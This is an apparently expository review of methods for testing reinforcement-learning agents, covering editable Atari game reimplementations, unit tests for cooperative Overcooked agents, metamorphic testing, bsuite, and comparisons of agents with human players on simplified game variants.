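| Relation to the original | Imitation | Original program, edited data | Imitation |

The speeds come from different hardware and different baselines, so the table cannot show how much faster JAXtari is than Toybox.

### Checking a rewritten game against the original

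According to Tosch and colleagues, nobody can copy these games exactly because the source code is unavailable, hardly any written specifications exist, and inferring a complicated program from its output is very hard. Even Atari's own documents are unreliable. The 2019 Toybox paper notes that the Breakout manual refers to a row of bricks that does not exist.

A direct check would be to feed the same actions to Toybox and the original game and compare the screens, but any small difference in timing would make the pictures diverge. Tosch and colleagues asked Atari enthusiasts for their opinion, but did not think that was enough because people and neural networks respond to different things, so they compared the performance of trained agents. For each game, they trained ten agents with each of three learning algorithms and had every agent play 30 games. The rankings were roughly the same in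 Toybox as in the original, except in Space Invaders, where the later levels differ so much from the first that the scores were not comparable.

Delfosse and colleagues made a similar comparison for JAXtari using learning curves, which plot an agent's return against the amount of training. They trained PPO agents from images in both versions of 15 games, with three seeds each. They report that the curves took similar paths and ended at returns of the same order of magnitude. This is a loose standard, since one return can be several times another of the same order of magnitude. They also report that agents found the same shortcuts in both versions of Kangaroo and Bank Heist.

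Learning curves and rankings compare two versions of a game only in the states that agents visit in ordinary play. This is a particular weakness for behavioural tests, because an edit may put the game in a state that no agent has visited. The rewritten game could behave differently from the original there without affecting the curves.

Comparing the rules themselves covers more ground, and JAXtari's developers do this in a procedure with four stages:

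1. A language model reads the official documentation and the original manuals, and writes a specification of the game's actions, mechanics, rewards and endings.
2. Another language model compares the specification with the code. It looks for rules that the code lacks, and for code that does not correspond to any rule.
3. Human experts check the code that matches a rule. Where the code contains something undocumented, they play the original game next to the new one to find out whether the behaviour is genuine.
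4. The developers train PPO agents on both versions and compare the learning curves.

In Frostbite, the player builds an igloo of 15 blocks by jumping on ice floes. Pressing the fire button reverses the floe's direction but removes one block from the igloo. The auditing model flagged code that stopped removing blocks once the igloo was complete, a rule missing from the specification. A person tried it in the original game and found that a finished igloo loses no blocks.

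The audit depends on the manuals, however. If the original game has a quirk that the manual omits and the programmers did not know about, the specification and the code will match, and neither model will have anything to flag. Someone would have to notice the quirk while playing.

Neither team claims that its games match the emulated ones exactly. Toybox's project page says that both it and the emulated games have idiosyncrasies, but that it captures the core gameplay. JAXtari generates random numbers and calculates positions differently from the emulator, and small discrepancies in timing and collisions may remain. JAXtari also does not include Atari's artwork. Users without a licence for the original games can use plain coloured rectangles instead, which preserve the mechanics but look quite different to an agent that learns from images.

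These differences matter little for comparisons within one version. If the performance of an agent trained in JAXtari's Pong collapses when the opponent freezes, the agent depended on the opponent's movement, even if the ball bounces slightly differently than in the original game. The differences matter more for conclusions about an agent trained elsewhere. Delfosse and colleagues warn that agents are so sensitive to small details that a policy trained in the emulator cannot simply be moved to JAXtari. A researcher who wants to examine an existing Atari agent therefore needs HackAtari, which runs the game that the agent learned. JAXtari is better suited to questions about a training method, because the researcher can train new agents with that method and test them in the same software.

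### When an edit is not a valid test

An edit can fail without causing an error. Suppose a tester wants to know whether an agent in Amidar avoids enemies, and places one just around the corner from the player. From watching the original game, Tosch and colleagues concluded that the enemies move in fixed loops and probably follow a lookup table of positions. If so, the game would read the enemy's next position from the table at the next step, and the enemy would jump back to its usual route. The agent's score would hardly change, and the tester might conclude, without having tested it, that the agent copes well with nearby enemies.

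Moving the enemies has a lasting effect only if their next position depends on their current one. Toybox therefore lets a tester replace the table with another rule, such as turning at random at each junction or chasing the player when there is a clear line of sight. But the enemies are then both closer to the player and moving in an unfamiliar way. To separate these effects, Tosch and colleagues tested each rule with the enemies in their usual starting places as well as close to the player.

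Other edits change the game but not what the agent observes. HackAtari's list of edits, *Modifications*, includes one for Pong that hides the opponent by removing it from the list of detected objects. This edit doesn't work with the default DQN agent, which observes the screen, where the paddle is still visible. In JAXtari, the object lists leave out internal variables such as the counters that determine when an enemy reappears. If a tester changes a counter, no agent can respond until the enemy reappears.

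Edits can also create situations that make little sense under the game's rules. HackAtari can straighten the river in River Raid, but objects still appear at their old positions, where the player may be unable to reach them. In Seaquest, a submarine game, stray projectiles can still kill the player after HackAtari has removed all the enemies, and the developers have not found a fix. A low score in either game might reflect the faulty edit rather than the agent.

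One safeguard is to train a reference agent on the edited game, as Witty and colleagues did in Amidar. However, an agent can fail even when the game is playable. When Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents for HackAtari on a version of Kangaroo without monkeys or coconuts, the agents scored nothing. Only the human scores, which averaged 12,200 points, showed that this version was playable.

Even a well-made edit may change what the agent ought to do. One of JAXtari's modifications of Bank Heist deducts 500 points for destroying a police car with dynamite, which the original game rewards. An agent that keeps doing what it learned in the original game will lose points, but it was given no information that the reward had changed. Some edits also combine several changes under one name. HackAtari's "no danger" version of Space Invaders stops the enemies from firing, but also removes the player's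 shields.

*JAXtari* (Delfosse and colleagues) recommends reporting results separately for visual changes, changes to the dynamics, changes to the reward, simplifications and harder variants. Making the cars in Freeway black is a visual change that doesn't affect the best way across the road, so a lower score suggests that the agent relied on the colours. A smaller paddle makes Breakout harder, so averaging scores across both changes would give a result that is difficult to interpret. Some edits belong in more than one group. For example, removing the monkeys from Kangaroo changes the dynamics and also simplifies the game. *JAXtari* therefore labels each modification with both the kind of change and its expected effect.

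## Turning a claim about behaviour into a test

A researcher who can edit a game still has to decide what the agent should do after the edit. To test a claim like "the agent has learned to avoid enemies", a program can only check a narrower condition, such as whether the player is still alive 200 steps after an enemy appears around the corner. Many results are hard to interpret because the condition does not quite match the claim.

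Software engineers face a similar problem with programs that work on almost every input but fail on a few. They write *unit tests*, each of which runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, adapted this practice to trained agents. Suppose the claim is that an agent can hit the ball in Breakout whatever the ball's starting angle. Turning it into a test takes roughly five steps:

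1. State the claim, including the states it covers. Here these are all starts from which the ball will reach the bottom of the screen.
2. Derive a prediction for one chosen state. If the ball starts at 40 degrees, the paddle should be underneath it when it comes down.
3. Fix the *verdict rule*, which is the condition for passing, and a time limit. The agent passes if the ball bounces off the paddle before the limit, and fails if the ball gets past.
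4. Vary details that should not matter, such as the paddle's starting position. Knott and colleagues found this more necessary than in ordinary software, because such details can change a learned agent's behaviour considerably.
5. Run every version many times, because the game and the policy may both be random, and report the proportion of passes.

Researchers have to state the prediction, and the rule for judging whether it held, before they run the agent. Otherwise, they can too easily reinterpret the claim to fit whatever the agent did.

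### Four case studies in Toybox

In 2019, Tosch and colleagues tested the claim about Breakout in one of four case studies using Toybox's editable games. They launched the ball at 72 angles, five degrees apart, including angles at which no training game had started. The agent, trained with PPO for 50 million steps, coped with most of them, though its scores varied a lot.

The exceptions show why the verdict rule matters. The researchers measured the game score, with a limit of four minutes. The agent scored nothing when the ball started horizontally, but no player could have scored, because Breakout has no gravity and the ball bounced from wall to wall without ever reaching a brick or the paddle. With some vertical launches, the agent kept hitting the ball with the exact centre of the paddle, so the ball went straight up and down the middle of the board and the agent made no progress. The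 agent failed in both cases if the measure is score, but if the measure is whether it hits the ball, the horizontal launch is not a valid test and the agent passed on those vertical launches.

The result rules out an agent that has merely memorised the ball's paths from its usual launches. It is weaker evidence about how the agent handles unusual angles later in the game, because the edit changes only the launch and the ball may return to a familiar path after a few bounces.

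The second study concerned a strategy called tunnelling, in which a player clears a whole column of bricks so that the ball can slip through the gap and bounce along the ceiling, destroying many bricks quickly. Agents often end up with tunnels, and researchers had described this as a high-level strategy that the agents learned. Tosch and colleagues gave an agent a nearly finished tunnel, with one brick left in the column, and recorded how many steps passed before that brick disappeared. They repeated this for every brick on the board. They expected the times to show some regularity, such as left-right symmetry, if the agent could build tunnels deliberately.

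They found no such pattern. The agent cleared one central column very quickly, and the column to its left and some bricks in the upper left a little more slowly. All the other bricks took longer, with about the same time for each. In the games they watched, the agent sent the ball to predictable places regardless of which bricks remained.

This is good evidence that the agent does not aim for the last brick wherever the tunnel is, but it does not show why. The agent may not recognise the opportunity, or it may be unable to steer the ball precisely enough. The result is still consistent with the tunnels in ordinary games, since an agent that keeps hitting the ball to the same places will eventually dig one there. The prediction was also loose, because an agent that scattered the ball evenly would produce symmetrical times without aiming at anything. A sharper test would compare two boards,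 one with only the target brick left in its column and one with only the bricks below the target removed. The target is equally exposed on both, but hitting it opens a tunnel only on the first.

Tosch and colleagues tested whether an agent playing Amidar avoids enemies or has only learned their timetable. They tried enemies that followed the original timetable, turned at random, chased the player, or bounced around the board in a pattern that players believe the original game uses. When the enemies started in their usual places, the agent made progress at first under every rule. It did surprisingly well when they started close to the player, because it used up its jumps, which let the player pass enemies unharmed, at the beginning of the game. When the researchers disabled jumping, the player died quickly under every rule except the original timetable, under which the enemies returned to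 their usual routes.

Tosch and colleagues concluded that the agents may have memorised the enemies' paths rather than learned to avoid enemies. The evidence fits that reading, but also others. Nobody tested whether a good player could survive without jumping when surrounded from the start, so the agents may have died quickly partly because the position was hopeless. The early jumps could be a response to nearby enemies or a habit that the agent has at the start of every game.

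The last study used Space Invaders, where the player can shelter from enemy fire under three shields. If the agent used the shields for protection, removing two of them should make it spend more time under the third. Tosch and colleagues recorded the agent's horizontal position throughout, because the score would not show where it had been. The positions it occupied most often were the same with three shields, one or none. So the agent does not seek out shields, although some of those positions may be under one. This may not be a fault, because even random actions score fairly well in Toybox's version of the game, so an agent has little reason to take cover.

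### Unit tests for Overcooked

Knott and colleagues went further and wrote tests that an agent either passes or fails. They used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, pour the soup into a dish and deliver it, and both receive 20 points. The researchers wanted agents that could work with people, and had first tried testing them with human partners. But people played so differently that only an enormous sample would have given a clear answer, and even then rare situations might not have come up.

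They began by listing situations a competent cook should be able to handle, then turned each into one or two concrete positions where the right behaviour would be obvious to a person. To find more situations, they watched trained agents play and also played with them, deliberately behaving oddly. The tests fall into three categories. In *state* tests, the right response is the same whoever the partner is. In *agent* tests, it depends on what the partner is doing. In *agent tests with memory*, the agent can recognise the problem only from the partner's earlier behaviour. For example, it cannot tell from a single moment whether a motionless partner has left the keyboard.

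| Category | Situation | Response required to pass |
|---|---|---|
| State | A finished soup is on the counter | Pick it up and deliver it |
| State | A dish or onion that the agent needs is on the counter | Pick it up |
| State | The agent is holding the wrong object | Put it down on the counter |
| State | The agent starts in an unlikely place | Carry on as normal |
| State | There is an unusual number of objects on the counters | Carry on as normal |
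| Agent | The partner is blocking the dispenser that the agent needs | Take the object from a counter instead |
| Agent | Both hold the same object, and the partner is closer to using it | Put it down |
| Agent | The agent is blocking the partner's path | Move out of the way |
| Agent with memory | The partner stands still | Take over the partner's tasks |
| Agent with memory | The partner acts at random | Take over the partner's tasks |

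Knott and colleagues developed the method on kitchens from earlier research, then designed four new ones to avoid fitting it too closely to the old ones. One has a corridor wide enough for only one cook, one is a large open room, and the other two have objects or pots in the centre. They ran each test 50 times from varied positions and reported the success rate.

To check that the tests were reasonable, the researchers ran them on a hand-written planning agent, which lists the tasks to be done, chooses one and works out a route. It passed 86 per cent of the state tests, 95 per cent of the agent tests and 75 per cent of the agent tests with memory. No agent trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65 per cent, and the planner's results show that impossible tests don't explain those low scores. The researchers had expected the planner to do badly on the memory tests, because it has essentially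 no memory apart from a routine that makes it act randomly when stuck. Many of those tests evidently don't require memory, so passing them is weak evidence that an agent has inferred anything about its partner.

The main experiment compared training methods. All the agents learned with PPO alongside simulated human partners, with five seeds for each method. Some partners were networks trained to imitate recorded human play, and others were versions of the planner with human-like hesitations and mistakes. In half of the comparisons, training episodes began in the usual position, and in the other half they began in positions taken from games between two people, which Knott and colleagues call "diverse starts". Besides running the unit tests, they measured each agent's average reward with 20 simulated partners that it had not trained with.

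Varied starts raised the average test score across the four kitchens in all but one combination of test category and training partner. Average reward stayed level for agents trained with imitation partners and fell for those trained with planning partners. Someone who looked only at reward would have concluded that varied starts were useless or harmful.

Average reward and test scores can diverge because a rare state, such as one with a soup abandoned on a counter, hardly affects average reward but counts as much as any other state in the test suite. An agent that practises from varied positions spends less of its training on common situations, so it may become slightly worse at them but much better at rare ones. If an agent will meet thousands of users, its designer has more reason to care about rare situations than average reward suggests, but the test scores do not measure how often those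 situations will arise.

The simulated partners are an even clearer example. Knott and colleagues report in an appendix that the best imitation networks earned an average reward of 71.8, modestly below the 77.7 earned by the planners fitted to human play. But the imitation networks passed 21 per cent of the state tests, while the planners passed 81 per cent.

The results for other training methods were less consistent. Training with 20 imitation partners instead of one improved both measures, but training with a group of planning partners usually made no difference or did harm, perhaps because the partners varied so much that learning became too difficult. A group containing both kinds raised the average reward without clearly improving the test scores. That gain came entirely from the kitchen with the corridor, and the partners used to measure reward were a mixture of the same two kinds.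 Varied starts generally helped, but in the kitchen with central pots they lowered the agent-test scores of agents trained with a planning partner.

### Later tests of collaborative agents

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *OvercookedV2* that unfamiliar states cause much of the trouble in Overcooked. When they played with published agents and left plates on several counters, the agents stood in corners or kept picking up and putting down the same onion. They next trained ten agents with different seeds in *self-play*, each with copies of itself, and then paired them with one another. For comparison, they trained ten more whose episodes began in positions sampled from games between the different agents. No agent in either group trained with another, so the second group could not develop shared habits.

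| Kitchen | Usual starts, with a copy | Usual starts, with a stranger | Varied starts, with a copy | Varied starts, with a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Varied starts more than doubled the average score with strangers in two of these kitchens, without lowering the score with a copy. The loss of reward that Knott and colleagues saw is therefore not inevitable, although the two studies used different kitchens, partners and starting positions. Gessler and colleagues concluded that most failures in Overcooked come from unfamiliar states and have little to do with coordination. That conclusion is a little strong for two of the five kitchens, where gaps of 71 and 44 points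 remained.

Their new kitchens require coordination. In some, only one cook can see which recipe to prepare, and a wrong delivery loses points. Varied starts were not enough to make agents work well with unfamiliar partners there. In one such kitchen, the agents averaged 161 points with copies of themselves and −55 with unfamiliar agents. Each pair had developed its own signals, such as placing a certain ingredient on the middle counter, which other agents could not interpret.

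Knott and colleagues had suspected that agents would also need practice in different kitchens. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) trained agents by self-play in randomly generated kitchens. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied both kitchens and partners. On 100 unseen kitchens, agents trained in a single kitchen failed, while their agent did better than one trained by self-play on varied kitchens. Their agent also earned the highest average return with 73 human participants in two of the standard kitchens, which it had not trained in. This supports varied training, but return with human partners still does not show whether the agent would, for example, deliver a soup that someone had forgotten.

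*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) describes a closer successor to the unit tests, the Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark for language models. In each of its 240 tasks, a teammate following a branching script creates a particular problem, such as pressing for an unsafe shortcut or withholding a fact. Other language models label the tested model's messages to choose the teammate's next line, but ordinary code checks the final outcome. Each task also has two control versions. In one, the model works alone with all the facts, and a task counts towards the model's score only if the model succeeds in this version. In the other, the scripted teammate behaves well. The 19 models passed most tasks with a well-behaved teammate, but their scores dropped by 20 to 47 points when the teammate caused trouble. The controls make it unlikely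 that the models failed because the underlying tasks were too hard, a possibility that the Amidar study could not exclude.

Varying the partner matters for language models too. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) studies a game in which a group must raise enough money to avert a loss. It concludes that self-play that looks cooperative is not sufficient evidence that an agent adapts to its partners. A model may contribute its fair share simply because that is its default response to the prompt.

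### When the right action is unclear

Knott and colleagues used only positions in which the right behaviour was unambiguous. In their example of an ambiguous position, the pot needs an onion, the soup will need a dish, and neither cook is holding anything. Fetching either object is reasonable, depending on what the partner prefers. They discarded such cases, which they found were relatively rare. The tests therefore leave out situations in which two partners must work out who does what, which is a large part of collaboration.

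Software engineers call a verdict rule a *test oracle*, and the difficulty of knowing the correct output the *oracle problem*. *AgentAssay* (2026) points out that this problem is acute for AI agents because they often have a range of acceptable behaviours rather than a single correct one. Knott and colleagues suggest that future tests list several reasonable actions and accept any of them. The empty-handed cook would then pass by fetching either object, but not by standing still. A longer list reduces the chance that a sensible agent will fail, but increases the chance that a poor one will pass by luck.

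The conclusion of a test can depend on which behaviour counts as a pass. In the negotiation tasks of Wu and colleagues, a teammate presses for its own division of the goods and threatens to leave. A model gets full marks for meeting all the criteria, including the best possible agreement, half marks for holding firm without full success, and nothing for giving in. The five leading models fully passed only 14 per cent of these tests. They asked about the teammate's needs in 99 per cent of runs, then accepted its weaker offer in 81 per cent. Yet the agreements preserved most of the available joint value, meaning the total for both sides, which the models were instructed to maximise. The same behaviour would have scored quite well under a rule that counted only joint value. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their rule rewards firmness, and report joint value separately.

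Another way round the problem is to compare an agent's behaviour in two related states without deciding what is right in either. This is *metamorphic testing*. *MetaSpace* (2026), which applies it to agents that navigate physical spaces, illustrates it with the sine function. A tester may not know the sine of some arbitrary number x, but does know that sin(x) = sin(π − x). If a program gives different answers for the two, beyond rounding error, it has a fault. In general, a metamorphic relation has the form

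$$r_i(x, y) \Rightarrow r_o(P(x), P(y))$$

Here P is the program or policy, x and y are two inputs, r_i is the relation between the inputs, and r_o is the relation that should hold between the outputs. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) applies the idea to reinforcement learning by treating states as the inputs and actions as the outputs. For instance, if a tester mirrors a symmetrical game from left to right, an agent that moved left should move right. The expected symmetry in the tunnelling study was an informal version of this.

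Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026), who present *Gimitest*, a tool for testing trained policies, stress that satisfying such a relation is necessary but not sufficient for correct behaviour. A violation shows a fault, but a pass proves little, since even an agent that never moves passes every mirror test.

A violation shows a fault only if the relation is necessary, which can be hard to guarantee. Gross and colleagues give the example of an agent that lands a spacecraft. If the tester doubles the gravity, the agent should use more thrust. But this need not hold for total thrust. If the craft starts and finishes at rest, the total upward push needed is its weight multiplied by the descent time, so an agent that came down in less than half the time would use less thrust in total, and might still land safely. To make the relation necessary, the tester would have to specify thrust while hovering,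 or hold the descent time fixed.

Verdict rules are programs and can contain mistakes. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) observes that these mistakes go unnoticed because every test run uses the verdict rule but none tests it. It proposes adapting *mutation testing*, in which engineers deliberately insert a fault into a program to see whether their tests detect it. Here, they insert the fault into the verdict rule. A simpler precaution for games is to run the tests on agents whose quality is already known. The planner in Overcooked showed that sensible behaviour usually passes. A deliberately damaged planner, such as one that never puts anything down, would show whether the relevant tests catch bad behaviour.

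### Checking a planning agent's predictions

For some agents, an evaluator can examine the predictions behind a decision as well as the decision itself. Lam and colleagues did this with a checklist method adapted from the testing of language software. Their agent plays Tug-of-War, a strategy game with two lanes, each with a base at both ends. Every 30 seconds, each player buys buildings that produce troops, which march and fight on their own. Before each purchase, the agent builds a tree of possible futures two moves deep. One learned component predicts the next state, another narrows down the actions to consider, and a third estimates the chance of winning.

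It would be hard for a person to identify the best purchase among hundreds, but easy to notice a prediction that breaks the rules of the game. The tester writes such rules as database queries, and the software finds every prediction in the tree that violates them. There are three kinds:

- *Static state rules* concern a single predicted state. There should be no troops of a given type if the player has no building that produces them.
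- *Transition rules* compare a state with the one predicted to follow it. A base can lose health but never regain it.
- *Symmetry rules* are metamorphic tests. If the tester swaps the two lanes, or the two players, the predictions should swap as well.

The developers applied the method to a game that their agent had lost, although it usually won 80 to 90 per cent of its games against other learned agents. The trees from this game contained 103,520 predicted transitions. In about a quarter (26,540), the health of the enemy's top base rose by more than the small margin allowed for error. The agent also predicted troops called immortals without the necessary building in 663 states, 611 of them at the last decision before it lost. Its predictions broke the equivalent rule for banelings, a cheaper type that it bought more often, only twice. The developers suspected that the agent had too little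 experience with immortals.

These are clear errors in the agent's model of the game, and its winning record did not reveal them. They may not have caused its loss, however, because a wrong prediction affects play only if it changes which purchase looks best. The developers did not test this by correcting the predictions and replaying the game.

Lam and colleagues also asked seven graduate students to write rules after half an hour of instruction. The students had studied reinforcement learning but did not know the game or the agent. Of the 126 rules they wrote, the researchers judged 98 to be logically correct and another 12 to describe what usually happens, so that a violation would deserve a closer look. The remaining 16 were wrong about the game, so a tester who counted violations of them would have blamed the agent for errors in the rules.

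The method requires a search tree whose states people can read. This excludes agents such as MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which plans with internal representations that people cannot directly interpret. It also excludes agents that do not plan, including the DQN and PPO agents in most of the studies above.

### One ability per task

*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues at DeepMind, 2019) instead introduces bsuite, a benchmark that tests learning methods, so agents train on the test tasks themselves and are scored from reward. The tasks are so small and specialised that reward is usually hard to earn without the ability being tested. Each task should target a single issue, leave out distractions, be challenging, come in a range of sizes, and finish within half an hour on an ordinary processor.

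The memory task shows the agent a signal, −1 or +1, at the first step and nothing informative after that. At the last step the agent must choose the matching action, and it receives +1 if right and −1 if wrong. An agent that doesn't remember the signal can only guess. Osband and colleagues varied the task's length from 1 to 100 steps and trained agents for 10,000 episodes. The score is the proportion of runs in which the agent's average *regret*, the reward it missed compared with perfect play, was less than 75 per cent of a random agent's. DQN, whose network had no memory, learned nothing beyond a length of one. An agent with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, did well up to about 30 steps and was no better than chance beyond that.

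Another task, deep sea, tests exploration. The agent starts in the top left corner of a grid with N rows and N columns, and drops one row at each step, moving left or right. Each move to the right carries a penalty of 0.01/N, but an agent that goes right every time receives an extra reward of 1 at the end. The penalties discourage the only route that leads to this reward. Random moves find that route with probability 2⁻ᴺ, which is about one in a thousand for N = 10 and one in a quadrillion for N = 50. Of the three methods tested, only Bootstrapped DQN, a variant designed to explore where its estimates are uncertain, kept learning as the grid grew.

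Osband and colleagues also ran an agent that acts at random. It scored badly in every category, which they took as confirmation that the scoring worked as intended. The Overcooked suite had no such check with an agent known to be bad.

In Overcooked, a low reward could come from poor route-finding, a bad partner or confusion over a stray plate. A low reward in the memory task has far fewer possible causes, so the reward can be used to decide whether the agent passes. Even so, the recurrent agent's failure beyond 30 steps could mean that its network cannot retain the signal for that long, or that 10,000 episodes were too few for it to learn to. Training it for longer might distinguish the two. Such simple tasks also provide limited evidence about behaviour in a larger game. An agent that remembers one signal for 30 steps in an empty corridor may still fail to notice that its Overcooked partner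 stopped moving 30 steps ago.

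## Making a game easier and comparing agents with people

Testing claims one at a time is slow, because someone has to work out a prediction for each claim and a rule for judging the result. A quicker method is to run a trained agent on many edited versions of its game and look for large drops in score, but a drop may only mean that the edited game is harder. In 2025, Delfosse and colleagues tried to rule this out by using HackAtari's memory edits mainly to make Atari games easier, and by having people play some of the same versions.

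### The argument from simplification

Earlier work had found that DQN agents do badly on harder versions of the games they trained on. Delfosse and colleagues point out that this does not show that the agents had learned the original games in the wrong way, because people also struggle when a game becomes harder. They therefore wanted *simplifications*, meaning variations on which people score at least as well as before. Spelled out, their argument is roughly this:

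1. An agent that has learned the skills a game requires will do at least as well on a version that requires no additional skill.
2. A version on which people do at least as well as before requires no additional skill.
3. People do at least as well on these variations, and agents do much worse.
4. Therefore the agents have not learned the skills that the original game requires, even if they score highly in it.

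Delfosse and colleagues also conclude that the agents rely on shortcuts, choosing "the right actions for the wrong reasons", and call such policies misaligned. The conclusion about shortcuts needs separate evidence, because an agent may lack a skill without relying on any particular shortcut.

In Freeway, the player crosses a busy road. One variation stops all the cars. Delfosse and colleagues describe this crossing as trivial, but on the project's web page they list crossing a road without moving cars among the simple tasks at which agents fail. A similar edit to Frostbite lines up the ice floes and holds them still. Another edit moves the shields in Space Invaders by one or three pixels, which people often do not notice.

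Some variations are harder to classify by reasoning alone. In one version of River Raid, the player can shoot only at obstacles that cannot be avoided. The player has fewer decisions to make, but also loses a weapon and a source of points. Researchers need scores from people to tell whether such a version is easier for them.

### People and agents on the same variations

Delfosse and colleagues tested five kinds of agent that learn from the screen: DQN, two refinements of it called C51 and i-DQN, PPO and IMPALA. They also tested several kinds that receive information about objects, including SCoBots, the agents from their earlier Pong research, which base their decisions on named quantities. Most agents had trained on the original game for 200 million frames, but those that saw masked images, described below, had trained for only 40 million. The tests covered 17 games with one to four variations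 each. The paper gives the total as 30 variations in one place and 32 in others.

Every kind of agent did worse on the variations overall. SCoBots lost the least, about 20 per cent of their human-normalised score. IMPALA still scored above the human experts on average. It uses a more complex image-processing network than the other agents that learn from the screen, which all use the same small one. Delfosse and colleagues infer that an agent's architecture affects its ability to adapt more than its learning algorithm does. But IMPALA also uses a different learning algorithm from the others, so its result doesn't show which of the two matters more.

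To compare agents with people, Delfosse and colleagues chose 15 games and one variation of each. They recruited players online and avoided professional gamers, because someone with general skill at video games might do well on the variation without using anything learned from the original. 160 people completed the study. The paper mostly reports results for 128 of them, though one passage gives the number as 134, so there were eight or nine people per game. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes as a test, and then played the variation for 15 minutes.

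People improved on most of the variations. IMPALA lost more than half of its performance on 10 of the 15, although it is one of the most robust agents that learn from the screen. People did worse too on the Ms. Pac-Man variation, so it is not a simplification by the researchers' definition, and an agent's lower score there may only reflect a harder game.

The players always met the original game first, which makes their improvement harder to interpret. They had been playing for about half an hour before they reached the variation and, unlike the agents, could keep learning during the test. In Pong, people improved by only three points when the opponent froze, which practice alone might explain. Practice could also hide a small increase in difficulty. A control group that played the original game twice would have shown how much people gain from an extra 15 minutes. The order matters less for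 stopped cars in Freeway, because removing the traffic probably wouldn't make the crossing harder for someone who already knows the game.

Delfosse and colleagues selected variations on which most agents had already done badly, so the gap between agents and people is probably wider than it would be on variations picked at random. The claim that agents fail at some easy games still holds, but 10 out of 15 is not an estimate of how often IMPALA would fail on easier games in general.

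### The performance-change formula

To say that an agent lost half of its performance, the researchers need a measure that works across games with different scoring. They use

$$PC = \frac{L_{\text{mod}} - L_{\text{org}}}{|L_{\text{org}}|}, \qquad \text{where } L = S - R$$

Here S is the agent's score, R is the score of a player who acts at random in the same version of the game, and L is the agent's lead over random play. The subscripts mark the modified and original games. The formula gives the change in the lead as a fraction of the original lead. If the agent beats random play in the original game, a value of 0 means its lead is unchanged, −1 means it scores the same as random play in the modified game, and anything below −1 means it scores worse than random play in the modified game.

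PPO's scores in Pong make a simple example. In the 2025 study PPO averaged 18 in the ordinary game and −15 when the opponent froze. Taking random play as −20.6 in both versions, the agent's lead was 38.6 points at first and 5.6 afterwards:

$$PC = \frac{5.6 - 38.6}{38.6} \approx -0.85$$

PPO therefore lost about 85 per cent of its lead over random play. Comparing the raw scores would make little sense because they have opposite signs.

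Subtracting the random score also corrects for edits that hand out points to everyone. In Bowling, PPO's score rose from 67 to 80, which looks like successful adaptation. But random play rose from 63.1 to 90.4, so PPO went from slightly better than random to worse than random. The formula gives

$$PC = \frac{(80 - 90.4) - (67 - 63.1)}{|67 - 63.1|} \approx -3.7$$

or a loss of 369 per cent, using the unrounded random scores. The sign is right, but the size means very little. PPO had hardly learned to play Bowling in the first place, and dividing by such a small lead magnifies any change. If its original score had been one point lower, the loss would have been about 463 per cent, and one point higher would have made it 314 per cent.

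IMPALA's Bowling result is even harder to interpret, because IMPALA scored below random play in both versions. It had no skill to lose, yet Bowling is one of the ten games in which it is counted as losing more than half of its performance. Without Bowling and Ms. Pac-Man, the count is eight or nine out of thirteen, which is still a majority, so the general finding holds.

Delfosse and colleagues average across games using the *interquartile mean*, which discards the top and bottom quarters of the results and averages the rest. This keeps an extreme value like the one from Bowling from dominating the average, but it doesn't make the value itself more meaningful. A simple rule, such as leaving out games in which the agent barely beat random play, would exclude such values.

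The formula also doesn't account for how much a good player could score in the modified game. Removing the enemies from Seaquest, for example, removes the points for destroying them, so even an excellent player's lead over random play might shrink. Human scores help show what a good player could achieve, but only for variations that people have played.

### Agents that see objects

If agents fail because they rely on irrelevant details in the image, removing those details should help. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) tested this with PPO agents in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*. Their software finds the objects on the screen and blanks out everything else before the image reaches the network. Each agent received one of four kinds of masked image, an ordinary greyscale image, or a list of numbers giving each object's position, size and other properties.

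| What the agent receives | Pong, opponent freezes | Pong, opponent hidden | River Raid | River Raid, straight river |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale screen | −4.4 | not given | 7,849 | 6,689 |
| Objects as they appear, background blank | 20.0 | 21.0 | 7,939 | 2,904 |
| White boxes in place of objects | 11.3 | 21.0 | 8,077 | 2,705 |
| Boxes shaded by type of object | 8.3 | 21.0 | 8,160 | 2,833 |
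| A separate layer for each type of object | 12.4 | 21.0 | 7,954 | 2,932 |
| List of object properties | −21.0 | −20.9 | not given | not given |

All six kinds of agent scored a perfect 21 in ordinary Pong. When the opponent froze, the agents that saw the objects as they normally appear lost only one point, while those that received the list of properties lost every point. The results in between are less certain. The reported interval for white boxes, for example, runs from −2 to 20. The agents that saw the full screen did better than the PPO agents in the 2025 HackAtari study, which averaged −15, so agents trained with the same method may depend on the opponent's paddle to different degrees.

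Blüml and colleagues suggest that a network tends to use whichever feature is easiest to extract, even if another would be more reliable. Their image network processes neighbouring parts of the picture together, so when only the objects remain, the ball's position next to the agent's own paddle may be the easiest feature to use. A list of numbers doesn't group nearby objects this way, so the ball's height has no such advantage over the opponent's.

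The masks also protected agents from changes in colour and other visual details across a wider set of games, partly because they show objects as white boxes whatever their colour. Performance still fell sharply when the rules or the way objects move changed. In Freeway, for example, agents with masked images did much worse when the cars behaved differently. Blüml and colleagues conclude that masking does not consistently prevent shortcuts.

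Masking made agents less robust to a change in River Raid. All the agents scored about 8,000 in the original game, although the masks hid the river. When the river was straight, the agents that saw the full screen lost 15 per cent of their score, while those with masked images lost between 63 and 67 per cent. The misplaced objects in HackAtari's straight river cannot explain this difference, because both groups played the same version. The agents that could not see the banks had probably learned to infer the river's course from the objects around them, which stopped working once the course changed. Masking the background removed some misleading details, but also information that the agents needed.

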